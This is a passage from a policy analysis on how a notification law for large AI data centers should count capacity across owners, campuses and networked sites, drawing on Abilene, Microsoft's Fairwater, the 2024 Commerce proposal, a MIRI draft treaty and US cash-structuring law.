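Local secrecy rules could obstruct even a confidential notification system. Ohio has shielded large projects such as data centers from its public-records laws, and officials who release information about them could face criminal charges. A county planner might reasonably hesitate to answer a national authority's questions. The notification law should explicitly allow local officials and contractors to give the authority information, regardless of any confidentiality agreements.

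### Who files, and how to count each chip once

If every party at Abilene had to report, Lancium, Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI could each file a notice for the same 824 MW. An official who added the four notices would record 3,296 MW. If the law instead required a notice from "the owner or operator", each party might assume that another had filed.

The operator of the entire site is the best choice to file the main notice. It knows the buildings, the power and the tenants' names, and California's AB 1577 gives it a similar duty. Before a site has an operator, the permit applicant should file. The chip owner would be a poor choice because it gets involved late. Oracle, for example, buys equipment near the end of construction. At Abilene it delivered the first racks in June 2025, a year after construction began, according to Crusoe (2025).

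The operator can't supply all the information, though. Oracle should report the number and type of chips, and OpenAI should report the capacity it uses at this site and what it has at others. Each would send a short supplement directly to the authority, as separate owners would on a campus with no common operator.

US share-ownership law divides responsibility in a workable way. Members of a group may file one joint statement, and each is responsible for the accuracy of the information about itself. A member is responsible for the others' information only if it knows or has reason to believe that the information is wrong. Under a similar rule, Crusoe would not be penalized because Oracle had miscounted its chips. But all the parties should share the duty to make sure that a main notice exists, so that a landlord and a tenant can't both avoid responsibility by blaming each other.

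To prevent double counting, the authority should give each site a number when it receives the first notice, and every later filing should use that number. The register would then list each building's capacity once, with the landowner, operator, chip owner and users attached to it. Searching for either Oracle or OpenAI would return the same 824 MW at Abilene, which the national total would include once. The authority would count the full capacity of a joint venture with two equal parents when testing either parent against the threshold, but would include it only once in the national total.

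The count should stay with the site when the parties change. Oracle and OpenAI announced a possible 600 MW expansion near Abilene in September 2025, but by March 2026 OpenAI had dropped its expansion plans and Microsoft had taken over the project next door. If the notice had been tied to OpenAI, it would have lapsed and Microsoft would have started a new one, perhaps after a gap. A notice tied to the site would have continued, with only the user's name changed.

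The penalty has to be large enough to influence companies of this size. Winston & Strawn doubted that the 2024 proposal would have "significant bite". The proposal created no new penalties, and under the existing survey rules a wilful failure to respond carried at most a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Abilene campus at $31.2 billion. A daily fine that rises with the unreported capacity would give the parties a better reason to agree on who files.

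## Counting separate sites that are joined by a network

Two data centers in different states can train one AI model together, but no sensible site boundary would include both. Counting everything a company owns or uses would combine them, but it would also include sites that do unrelated work. Suppose the threshold is 100 MW and a company has three 60 MW sites in different states. Two train a model together, and the third runs a chatbot for customers. Counting by site gives three facilities of 60 MW, none of which needs a notice. Counting by company gives 180 MW. Counting by joint work gives one facility of 120 MW and another of 60 MW. This last method comes closest to telling an authority concerned about large training runs what it wants to know.

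A drafter who wants to count sites together when they work jointly has to define what joins them. The link could be the cable between the sites, the jobs they run together, or their owner's plans for them.

### How several sites train one model

An AI model contains a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which training changes in small steps to improve the model's output. In a common method of sharing this work, each site holds a full copy of the model and gets its own portion of the training data. The chips at each site run a batch of that data through their copy and calculate gradients, which show how to change each parameter to reduce the errors. The sites then exchange and average their gradients, and each site uses the average to update its copy. This makes the copies identical again before the next batch begins.

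For example, suppose one parameter has the value 0.50. The first site calculates that it should rise by 0.04, and the second that it should rise by 0.02. After the exchange, both sites raise it by 0.03, to 0.53. The chips repeat this for every parameter in every batch.

In synchronous training, every site waits for the data exchange to finish before it continues. One slow connection can leave all the other chips idle, as Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft Azure, explains in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. Even moderately large models can require an exchange of hundreds of megabytes every few seconds, according to *ScaleAcross* (2026), a paper on designing networks for training across sites. Distance adds a delay, which *PowerScale* (2026) puts at tens to hundreds of milliseconds for sites in different cities, states or continents.

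The sites can exchange gradients directly or send them to central servers that combine them and return the result. With central servers, two sites can work on one model even if no cable runs directly between them, so a rule should cover indirect connections too.

Companies can also divide the model itself, so that each group of chips holds only some of the parameters. *PowerScale* says that Microsoft divides the model between its linked sites. In Microsoft's own account, each chip processes a slice of the data and shares its results, which sounds more like the method above, though a large job can combine the two. The counting rule shouldn't depend on which method a company uses, because either way the sites are training one model.

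### What companies have disclosed

Google was early to disclose that it had trained a model in multiple data centers. According to *Gemini* (2023), its technical report on the first Gemini models, it trained Gemini Ultra this way on its own TPUv4 chips. It divided the model within each large group of chips and the data between groups, and considered its network fast enough for synchronous training. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google again trained synchronously in multiple data centers for a later family of models, using groups of 8,960 chips each.

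Google's descriptions do not give the distance between the data centers or the capacity of the links. The data centers could be neighbouring buildings on one campus, in which case counting by site would already combine their capacity. The Gemini reports are good evidence that large-scale training across data centers works, but weaker evidence that it works over long distances.

In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had linked a new AI data center in Atlanta, which had begun operating the month before, to one in Wisconsin. The two are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. Microsoft calls this type of data center Fairwater and plans to link others under construction around the country. It spread the work across sites because of the availability of land and power, which also leads developers to build in phases.

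The Fairwater sites share a dedicated fibre network. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the company delivered more than 120,000 new fibre miles across the United States in a year. The dedicated network combines newly built fibre with older fibre that Microsoft had acquired years before and repurposed. An inspector who finds an old cable between two sites therefore can't rule out that they will be used together to train a model.

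Microsoft says connections between chips inside a site run at 800 gigabits per second. Neither announcement gives the capacity of the link between Wisconsin and Atlanta, which is a separate figure. The delay on that link is at least 5.6 milliseconds each way, because light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in glass fibre and the sites are 700 miles (about 1,130 kilometres) apart.

Microsoft presented the network as a way to train new models across sites in weeks instead of months. It did not name a model it had already trained this way, and Russinovich said of the need to train across several regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet." The announcement is evidence that the link is installed and that Microsoft plans to use it, but not that a training run has been completed over it.

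Publications from 2026 suggest that training a model across several data centers is spreading, at least among large developers. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) describes the practice as becoming "more commonplace", but its two examples, Gemini and INTELLECT-1, are several years old. INTELLECT-1, which its developers trained across three continents in 2024, has ten billion parameters, which is small by the standards of the largest AI companies.

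*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) says that a training cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs, the type of chip most used for AI, "inevitably spans" multiple data-center buildings. It describes a network that joins hundreds of thousands of GPUs in nearby buildings. The communication delay between buildings is about 30 times the delay within a rack, so the system keeps each copy of the model within one building and exchanges results between copies.

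### Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 proposal

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, revoked in 2025, required companies to report large computing clusters. The order's definition (Federal Register, 2023) was meant to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own. The department proposed one in September 2024, in the quarterly reporting rule. The table compares the order with the proposed regulation (Federal Register, 2024).

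| Condition | Executive Order 14110 | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the machines | "physically co-located in a single datacenter" | None |
| Type of connection | "transitively connected by data center networking" | "transitively connected by data center networking" |
| Speed of connection | Over 100 Gbit/s | Greater than 300 Gbit/s |
| Theoretical maximum computing capacity for training AI | 10^20 operations per second | Greater than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |

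"Transitively" means that if machine A is connected to B and B to C, all three belong to the same cluster, even if A and C have no direct connection. "Without sparsity" excludes the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros in a calculation. The proposal also counts multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations. These details make the capacity figure more precise, but the proposal doesn't specify how many bits each number has, so the figure still depends on whether 8-bit or 16-bit speeds are used.

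A cluster had to meet every condition in the order to be reportable. Suppose a company trains one model on 60,000 H100s in Wisconsin and another 60,000 in Georgia. Each site can perform about 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second, and together they can perform 1.2 × 10^20. Neither site would have been reportable, however fast the link between them.

The order could also have missed clusters on a single campus, because it didn't say whether a "single datacenter" meant a building or a campus. Its threshold was equivalent to about 101,000 H100s when counting 16-bit operations. If a cluster that size has to span several buildings, reading "datacenter" as one building would have excluded almost every H100 cluster large enough to report. Fewer chips would reach the threshold if the count used 8-bit operations or the chips were newer, so some reportable clusters might have fitted in one building.

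The single-data-center condition also affected the order's separate rules on foreign customers of US cloud companies. These companies were to report when a foreign customer trained a model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Until the Commerce Department set other criteria, a model met this description if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster of the kind in the table. Under a literal reading, a run of that size split across two data centers would not have qualified. The order's duty on companies developing large models had no such gap, because it depended on the number of operations used for training, wherever the chips were.

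Dropping the location condition in 2024 seems to bring multi-site clusters into the count. But the proposed regulation still requires "data center networking", which a lawyer could read as the network inside a data center. On that reading, a 700-mile cable between two sites would not qualify. The department's introduction to the proposal describes the same condition as just "networking", which would include the cable. The introduction suggests that the broader reading is right, but companies would have had to follow the regulation's wording. Adding "within or between data centers" would have settled the question.

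The higher speed also narrowed the definition in one respect, because a cluster in one data center with machines connected at 200 Gbit/s met the order's condition but not the proposal's. The department did not explain why it chose 300 Gbit/s. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters, so the rule might initially have applied to no one.

Without a location condition, the word "transitively" matters much more. If Wisconsin has a link faster than 300 Gbit/s to Atlanta, and Atlanta has one to a third site, all three form one cluster, as does any further site connected to them by a link that fast. If a company has a fast national network, the cluster could include nearly all its computing capacity, and counting by cluster would then differ little from counting across the whole company.

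### The covered chip cluster

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a draft agreement that would move clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, called "covered chip clusters", into monitored facilities. Under the draft, chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they are networked to work together.

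Any one of these connections is enough. If ten H100s at each of two sites 500 kilometres apart are training one model, a definition like the executive order's would treat the sites as separate clusters at any size threshold, because they are not in one data center. The MIRI draft would treat them as one cluster of 20 H100s because they share work, regardless of the link's speed. Replacing "and" with "or" therefore does as much to cover separate sites as lowering the required speed.

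The first version of the draft measured a cluster's size only by its computing capacity. The current version also covers a cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. MIRI's team added the memory limit because of developments in distributed training. A cluster of other chips can exceed one limit without exceeding the other. An H200, for example, performs as many operations per second as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten H200s exceed the memory limit, but it takes 17 to exceed the computing limit.

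The size threshold is about 6,300 times lower than the executive order's because it serves a different purpose. The agreement would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations, and Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to perform that many. They chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so ordinary people with a few chips at home would not form a cluster by accident.

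A notification authority could not simply copy the draft's definition and raise the size threshold. The draft combines chips in the same place even if unrelated tenants own them, so the rule would again count neighbours who have nothing to do with a project. That is acceptable in an agreement meant to put nearly all AI chips in monitored facilities, but a notification rule would do better to use its site boundary for chips in one place and a separate test for chips in different places.

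Other parts of the draft are easier to adopt. Governments would have to keep a register of covered clusters, including the chips' "associated interconnects" (the equipment that connects them), and update it at least every 90 days. An authority with this register would know which sites to examine together. Governments would also have to avoid spreading chips across so many sites that they could not feasibly monitor them all.

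The draft also has an anti-avoidance clause. Governments may not divide or reassign chips "to evade" the duty, or to make a covered cluster no longer count as one. Both parts seem to concern the reason for the division, so the clause might not apply to a cluster that an owner split for lack of electricity. The shared-work test fills this gap because it applies whatever the reason for the split. The draft also prohibits networking small unmonitored stocks of chips into a covered cluster, or rotating them among sites to defeat monitoring.

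### What a bandwidth figure measures

Both US definitions and the MIRI draft use bandwidth, the amount of data that a connection can carry per second. A calculation shows what such a figure means for training. Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion parameters, and one site sends the other 2 bytes for each parameter. A byte is 8 bits, so the amount of data is:

2 bytes × 10^12 = 2 × 10^12 bytes = 16 × 10^12 bits

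At 300 Gbit/s, sending it takes:

(16 × 10^12) ÷ (300 × 10^9) ≈ 53 seconds

The exchange would take 160 seconds at 100 Gbit/s. For a model with ten billion parameters, it would take only about half a second at 300 Gbit/s. The same link can be slow for one model and fast for another, so no single bandwidth figure separates sites that can train together from sites that can't.

The calculation assumes that the link runs at full speed and carries no other traffic. It also leaves out the delay caused by distance, but the 5.6 milliseconds between Wisconsin and Atlanta would add almost nothing to 53 seconds. For an exchange of this size, the link's capacity matters much more than its length. Distance is therefore a poor measure of whether sites can work together, which is a weakness of any rule that would combine only sites within, say, 100 miles of each other.

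Bandwidth measures how much data a link can carry, regardless of how the link is used. A 300 Gbit/s link can carry 3.24 petabytes in a day, enough for 1,620 of these exchanges. A rule based on bandwidth would treat the link the same way if a cloud company used it to copy customers' files between cities or kept it idle as a spare.

The drafter must also say which bandwidth to measure. Suppose the two sites with 60,000 H100s each have 7,500 eight-chip servers per site, and each server can send 3,200 Gbit/s into its own site's network. Ten links of 200 Gbit/s each join the sites. Whether the connection exceeds 300 Gbit/s depends on how an inspector reads the rule. For example, each link is below that figure, but the ten links together carry 2,000 Gbit/s.

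| What the inspector measures | Gbit/s | Above 300 Gbit/s? |
|---|---|---|
| One server's connection to its own site's network | 3,200 | Yes |
| One link between the sites | 200 | No |
| All ten links between the sites | 2,000 | Yes |
| The ten links' capacity per server at one site | 0.27 | No |

The 2024 proposal can be read in several of these ways. Its phrase "a set of machines transitively connected" suggests that every connection along the route must exceed 300 Gbit/s, but it is unclear whether ten parallel links count as one connection. The MIRI draft is clearer because it uses the total bandwidth between separate servers.

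The best measure of the links between sites is their total capacity. The chips can use all ten links at once, which reduces the exchange from 80 seconds over a single link to 8 seconds. The total also stays the same however the owner divides the capacity among cables. The rule should specify whether it counts each direction separately, and whether it means the capacity of the equipment now installed or the maximum the fibre could carry. Owners can raise the capacity of an existing cable by replacing the equipment at its ends, so a site could cross the threshold without new cables.

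Even a clearly defined limit on total bandwidth doesn't suit every size of site. The MIRI draft's 25 Gbit/s is a reasonable threshold for clusters of a few dozen chips. Between the two large sites in the example, it would be only 3.3 Mbit/s per server at one site, roughly what one video stream uses. Almost any two large data centers with a modern connection would exceed it, including ones that never work together.

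### Choosing between links, joint use and plans

Installed bandwidth is an attractive test because links leave physical evidence. An inspector can examine the equipment at each end, read the fibre lease and compare both with the operator's notice, without seeing the model or the data. The link also has to exist before the sites can train together, so an authority may learn of it before a training run begins.

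The main objection to counting sites together based on bandwidth alone is that ordinary cloud regions also have fast links between them. A cloud region is a group of data centers that a cloud company offers to customers as one location. The company needs these links to copy data between regions and to keep services running if one region fails. But cloud systems typically keep each training job within a single region to avoid the cost of communicating over long distances, according to *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026). A bandwidth rule would therefore count many groups of regions as large clusters even though nobody uses them for joint training.

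This is a strong objection to using bandwidth as the whole test, but links can still provide useful evidence. Microsoft contrasts its Fairwater sites with traditional data centers, which run millions of separate applications for many customers. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* reports that Microsoft's network between AI sites is not shared with general cloud traffic. A company that pays for a separate network between AI sites probably expects them to work together. A fast general-purpose link is much weaker evidence of this.

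A dedicated network doesn't prove that sites should be counted together either. Microsoft also uses its network to connect older supercomputers and to move different kinds of AI work to wherever chips are free. Two sites on the network might spend months on separate jobs. Regulators could reasonably count sites on a dedicated AI network together unless the operator shows that it keeps their training jobs separate.

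A test of actual joint use is the most accurate, since it counts sites together only when they work on one model. It avoids the objection about cloud regions, and a company can't escape it by using a different type of connection. But Microsoft hopes to finish some jobs in weeks, so if companies report joint use quarterly, the authority may learn of a run only after it has ended. An inspector would also need records showing which chips worked on which job, which operators may consider very sensitive.

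The drafter would also have to define joint work carefully. Microsoft notes that training is no longer one continuous job. It can include pre-training on large amounts of data, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks) and the production of artificial training data. Suppose one 60 MW site updates the model while another produces the attempts it learns from. If joint work means only exchanging gradients, the second site doesn't count, even though the training depends on it. The 2024 proposal defined training more broadly, as any process by which a model "learns from data using computing power". Under that definition, producing the attempts would probably count as training, but it is less clear whether producing artificial data months earlier would.

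A good rule could count all sites that supply computing to train one model, including sites that generate attempts or data mainly for that model. It should exclude sites that only store the data or run the finished model for customers. Otherwise, almost every data center an AI company uses would eventually count as part of the cluster.

For advance notice, it is safer to count the most that a customer can use at each site than to count only the chips on its current job. Suppose a customer uses 30 MW at each of two 60 MW sites for one model. Counting only those chips gives 60 MW, which is more accurate on the day of the count. But Microsoft's system can reassign chips as demand changes, and the job could grow to fill both sites without any construction. The authority should therefore count the full 120 MW unless the customer's contract limits it to 30 MW at each site, in which case the total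 is 60 MW.

Intended use is the only one of the three tests that an authority can apply to sites that don't yet have chips. In a permit application, a company can state that a planned data center in Georgia will train models together with an existing site in Wisconsin, several years before the two sites exchange any data. The authority can check that statement against network plans, chip orders and customer contracts. Sometimes the company announces its intention, as Microsoft did.

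Plans for joint training can be as vague as plans for a campus's final size, and a developer may not know what its customers will train in three years. A test of intended use should therefore not depend on proving intent. The rule can require the operator and its main customer to state which other sites they plan to use for the same model, and to update that statement before the plan changes. If they say they don't know, a dedicated link between the sites can still create a presumption of joint use.

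Each type of evidence is useful at a different stage. At the permit stage, the parties state their plans. Once the network is ready, the operator reports dedicated links to other AI sites and their total capacity. Before any training run across sites begins, the customer confirms which sites will take part, and those sites count together even if the network created no presumption that they should. Inspectors could later measure traffic to check the customer's statement. Under this approach, bandwidth determines which links an operator must describe, so a drafter can set the bandwidth threshold fairly low without treating every well-connected cloud region as one facility.

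These statements would have to cover more than one company. Microsoft's network is meant to support OpenAI as well as Microsoft's own AI teams, and a customer could also rent sites from two cloud companies and train one model on both. Each cloud company would know about its own site and its end of the link, but might not know what happens at the other end. The customer that decides which jobs run on the chips should therefore be responsible for naming all the sites, and each operator should confirm the part it can see.

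## Testing the counting rules on one project and combining them

Suppose a country sets its notification threshold at 100 MW of IT power, and three companies, X, Y and Z, build four buildings there for one AI company. Campus A has three neighbouring buildings of 40 MW each. X owns the first, which gets power in January 2028, Y owns the second, which gets power in January 2029, and Z owns the third, which gets power in January 2030. Campus B, 50 km away, has one 70 MW building, which X also owns and which gets power in July 2030. The AI company uses all 190 MW, and a fast link lets it train one model across both campuses.

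We assume that each owner operates its own buildings and has no others. Notice is due twelve months before power reaches the building that takes the counted total to 100 MW. Abilene took about a year from the start of construction to the first racks.

### What each rule counts

| Rule | What it adds together | Largest total | Notice due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single building | Nothing | 70 MW | Never |
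| Campus | The three buildings at A | 120 MW at A | January 2029 |
| Common owner | X's buildings at A and B | 110 MW for X | July 2029 |
| Common user and network | All four buildings | 190 MW | January 2029 for 120 MW, with an update to 190 MW in July 2029 |

If the rule counts each building separately, the authority gets no notice, even though the AI company ends up with nearly twice the threshold. At 1 kW per chip, the company has about 190,000 H100-equivalents.

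An official can apply the campus rule using a map and the permit files, without knowing who the customer is. But the rule does not cover B, because B is a single 70 MW building and falls below the threshold.

The owner rule covers B but leaves out the 80 MW that Y and Z own. It works here only because X owns a building on each campus. If a fourth company owned B, or if X sold its first building to an investor before July 2029, no owner would have more than 70 MW.

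Only the user rule counts all 190 MW. However, the date of notice under that rule depends on when the AI company signs its contracts, and the table assumes that the company signs for each building a year before power arrives. If the company rented the whole project in a single deal in December 2029, the user rule would count nothing until then, when two buildings would be running and the third would be a month from getting power. The campus rule would have produced a notice eleven months earlier.

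The user's total is 190 MW with or without the dedicated link between A and B. When the authority doesn't know who the customer is, the link is a good reason to ask whether A and B have the same customer.

An authority that used both the campus rule and the owner rule would receive notices for 120 MW and 110 MW. Adding them gives 230 MW, which is 40 MW too high because both notices include X's first building. Site numbers on the notices would let the authority find the duplicate.

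Totals for this project vary just as widely under existing definitions, even with 100 MW in place of their own thresholds. The total would be at most 70 MW under the EU's accident rules and US air-pollution permits, 110 MW for X under the control test in US merger law, and 120 MW under Florida's water-permit definition. It would be 190 MW under the MIRI draft, and also under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal if a cable between sites counts as "data center networking".

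### Adding the construction dates

The first table uses a running total. The next one shows when notice would be due if the rule instead counted the full plan from the start, or only the capacity added within any 18 months.

| Capacity counted | Full plan | Running total | Additions within 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus A | January 2027 | January 2029 | Never (at most 80 MW) |
| Owner X | January 2027 | July 2029 | Never (at most 70 MW) |
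| The AI company | January 2027 | January 2029 | July 2029 (110 MW) |

At campus A, counting the full 120 MW plan triggers a notice for the first building, while counting the running total triggers one for the third. An 18-month window never includes more than two of the buildings, because they get power a year apart.

Lengthening the window to 24 months might not help. If the first building gets power on 1 January 2028, a two-year window starting that day ends on 31 December 2029, one day before the third building gets power on 1 January 2030. A late transformer delivery could therefore determine whether a developer's building falls within the window.

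The January 2027 dates depend on somebody disclosing the full plan, which is less likely with three owners than with one. X might truthfully tell the authority that it plans 40 MW at A and knows nothing about its neighbours' intentions. The authority would then need other evidence, such as a substation that can supply 120 MW or a contract giving the AI company an option on the later buildings. Without such evidence, the running total still triggers a notice in January 2029. By then 80 MW is running or about to start, but the authority still has a year before the third building gets power and 18 months before B does.

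### A campus with thirty unrelated tenants

Another example is a colocation campus the same size as A. One landlord owns and operates three 40 MW buildings and rents them to 30 unrelated tenants, who get 4 MW each. One tenant processes payments, another stores medical scans, and a few train small AI models. Each tenant has room for about 4,000 H100s.

The campus rule counts 120 MW and requires a notice, as it does at A. The owner rule does the same if it counts by building owner, because the landlord owns all three buildings. But no tenant can use more than 4 MW, so the total is 30 times the most that any one of them can use. An authority looking for large training runs would spend its time on the wrong campus. The user rule counts 30 users of 4 MW each and correctly requires no notice.

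The authority still has a reason to keep the campus on its register, though not to treat it like campus A. Tenants leave, and an AI company that took over 25 of the 30 spaces would have 100 MW without any construction. If the tenants are resellers, the company could also rent computing from them, and the landlord might not know about it.

The user rule gives the best answer in both cases, but it relies on facts that emerge late and that the authority may struggle to check. Anyone can check the facts behind the campus rule, but it treats the two campuses the same way. These weaknesses are the main argument for using several tests and letting the parties correct the result.

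### A combined rule in plain words

A combined rule could read as follows. The 20 MW figure is only an illustration.

1. Anyone who plans or runs an AI data center site with at least 20 MW of IT power registers it before construction starts. The registration gives the location, the planned power of each building with dates, the ultimate parent of each owner, and the main customers if they are known.
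2. A full notice is due twelve months before power arrives if any one of three totals will reach 100 MW: the capacity on one campus, the capacity that one ultimate parent has at all its sites, or the capacity that one company may use at all sites. A company already above 100 MW adds each new site to its existing notice.
3. Each total includes planned capacity. If the developer states no plan, the authority counts what the grid contract or the substation can supply.
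4. The authority treats neighbouring buildings, and sites joined by a dedicated link, as one project unless the parties show that they have separate power, networks and customers. Parts that pass this test count separately in every total.
5. These duties apply whatever the reason for dividing a project. Dividing one in order to prevent a notice, or misstating the facts, is a separate offence.

Under this rule, X registers its first building by January 2027. If the substation can supply 120 MW, or the AI company's contract covers the later buildings, the full notice is due immediately. Otherwise the register shows 40 MW at A in 2027 and 80 MW in 2028, and Z's registration triggers the notice in January 2029. X must add campus B by July 2029.

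X, Y and Z might try to show that their buildings are independent. They have different owners and could have separate grid connections, but they would fail on the third point because they share a customer. This is the right result, since the shared customer is the reason the authority cares about the project.

The landlord of the colocation campus would register it and, because the total is 120 MW, would have to file a full notice. It could then be released from the notice by showing that its 30 tenants are independent. This requires the words "in every total" in the fourth clause, because if independence removed the tenants only from the campus total, the landlord would still have 120 MW as the owner. The landlord should confirm once a year that no tenant has grown past, say, 20 MW.

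The lower tier serves two purposes. It gives the authority the parts that it needs for its own addition, and it covers sites that are worth knowing about even though they are too small for a full notice. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required reports on training runs of more than 10^26 operations. If 40,000 H100s work at 40% of their maximum speed, an assumption that large runs can plausibly meet, the time they need for such a run is:

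10^26 ÷ (40,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 6.3 million seconds, or 73 days

A single 40 MW building could thus complete a run of that size in under three months, and a 20 MW site in about five. A drafter mainly concerned about runs of this size should probably also set the main threshold below 100 MW.

Developers could also keep sites small to stay below the lower threshold for registration. Ten 19 MW sites would each avoid registration despite totaling 190 MW. The sixth site would bring the owner's or user's total to 114 MW and trigger a full notice, but the authority would be relying on that company to add up its own sites. Keeping the registration requirements very light reduces the temptation to avoid them. The dispute over Zapad 2017, for example, concerned the heavier of two duties.

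A tiered rule can still be burdensome. In early 2026 the Commerce Department drafted an export rule with easier treatment for shipments of up to 1,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware, and withdrew it in March. The department had promised to avoid the burdens of the Biden administration's framework, but people familiar with the draft told Reuters that it also seemed quite burdensome (Freifeld 2026).

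### Clauses about purpose and clauses about effect

The fifth clause separates the duty to notify from the punishment for avoiding it. US law on cash reporting makes a similar separation. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and customers can divide a large sum into smaller ones to try to avoid a report. One rule addresses the effect of dividing the sum, and another addresses the customer's purpose in doing so.

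Banks use the effect rule to decide when to add transactions together. Under eCFR's *Aggregation*, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in or out during one business day. It must include transactions at all its domestic branches. If a customer deposits $6,000 in cash at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon, and the bank knows that both deposits are hers, it reports $11,000, whatever her reason for making two deposits.

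The purpose rule is a criminal ban on "structuring", which means dividing transactions "for the purpose of evading" a report. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a maximum penalty of five years in prison, or ten if the offender is also breaking another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

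The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) shows why a legislature might want both. In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno casino. He returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him that it would have to report a cash payment of more than $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check. Banks also had to report large cash transactions, so he bought several checks, each for less than $10,000 and from a different bank.

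Today's adding rule would probably not cover what he did, because each bank would know about only one transaction. The ban on structuring did cover it, and a jury convicted him. He admitted that he had divided the money to avoid the reports. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction five to four, because the law at the time punished only "willful" violations and the government had not proved he knew that structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within the year, but prosecutors must still prove that the defendant's purpose was to evade a report, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction*.

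Purpose can be hard to prove because people divide things for many reasons. The Court mentioned a person who makes small deposits for fear that the bank's reports will attract burglars, and another who wants to hide his wealth from a former spouse. It also recalled an older example of a two-cent tax on checks of $20 or more, which a careful person could avoid by writing two $10 checks. With an effect clause, the government could have added the two checks together and collected the two cents without accusing anyone of trying to avoid the tax.

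The difficulty would be greater with data centers. X, Y and Z could say that their lenders wanted separate companies and that the grid could deliver only 40 MW a year, and both statements could be true. Proof of another motive would probably be in internal messages. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the think tank IAPS, recommended a voluntary way for company staff and outsiders to report to the Commerce Department. Such reports might reveal some of that evidence.

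Courts are also slow. More than five years passed between Ratzlaf's evening at the casino and the Supreme Court's decision, even though he had admitted the central fact. An authority that had to prove purpose before it could demand a notice would usually get the notice after the training run.

The number of convictions is weak evidence of how well the ban on structuring transactions works. TRAC's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, a page of US enforcement statistics, listed four convictions for fiscal year 2026. There may be so few because prosecutors find the charge hard to prove or prefer other charges, or because the ban deters people.

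One weakness of the effect rule for cash, which a data-center rule could inherit, is that it only combines transactions made within a single business day. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,500 on Monday and again on Thursday triggers no report, much as campus A escapes the 18-month window. For businesses other than banks, the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) also covers instalments and related transactions, which is closer to what a rule for projects built in phases needs.

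A more serious weakness is that the rule relies on knowledge. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that runs the reporting system, received a question about a customer who gave $7,000 in cash to each of two agents of one money-transfer company on the same day. Neither agent knew about the other payment, but the company knew about both. Whether anyone must add the two payments depends on whose knowledge counts. The rule for casinos treats the casino as knowing what its officers and employees learn in the course of their work, according to FindLaw. A notification law should likewise treat a cloud company as knowing what its sales, network and construction staff know.

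That still wouldn't help when the parts belong to different companies. X may not know what Y and Z are planning, just as none of Ratzlaf's banks knew about the others. The register solves much of this problem because each owner reports only its own part and the authority adds up the parts. Once the total passes 100 MW, the authority can tell the owners that a full notice is due. X should face no penalty for the months in which it could not have known that a notice was due.

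A purpose clause is still useful as a backup because it covers arrangements that the drafter did not foresee, as the structuring ban did for checks from different banks. Florida's ban on dividing a load among separate connections and the MIRI draft's ban on dividing chips both depend on purpose, while the EU Court of Justice did not require proof of purpose in its rulings on divided projects. A drafter would do best to base the duty to notify on an arrangement's effect and reserve heavy penalties for people who meant to prevent notification.

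### Paperwork

The best available figures on the reporting burden come from the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal. The department estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded its thresholds and that answering its survey would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year, according to the Federal Register. That is about 333 hours per company, or 83 hours per quarterly report, if there are 15 companies, and 1,000 hours per company if there are five.

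CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) called 333 hours a vast underestimate, and the software association SIIA (2024) reached a similar conclusion from its members' experience. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said the work would require contributions from the teams that manage a company's computing infrastructure, build its models and test them, from the business staff who forecast customers' needs, and from lawyers.

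The Chamber's list is plausible, and some companies had already answered a mandatory survey that the department sent out in January 2024. But none of the three groups offered its own figure. If the estimate was ten times too low, each company would need 3,333 hours a year, which would cost about $670,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. A 100 MW site costs about $3.8 billion at Abilene's estimated cost per megawatt, so the paperwork would be a nuisance but would give companies little reason to build elsewhere.

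Much of the work would also have had little to do with counting capacity. The proposal listed four topics for the department's follow-up questions, and all of them concerned AI models, including their security and safety test results. A register of sites would need locations, megawatts, dates and names, most of which a developer has already assembled for its permits and grid connection.

No one found out which side was right about the hours. The advocacy group ARI says the Biden administration never published a final rule, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that President Trump rescinded the underlying executive order on 20 January 2025.

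A combined rule would reach more companies than the 2024 proposal, and the 20 MW tier would include some small ones. SIIA worried about start-ups in particular, but start-ups usually rent their computing, and under the combined rule the operator would register the site. The risk of excessive paperwork is greater at the colocation campus, where a carelessly drafted rule could make all 30 tenants answer the full survey. At 333 hours each, they would spend 9,990 hours, about twice what the department expected for the whole country.

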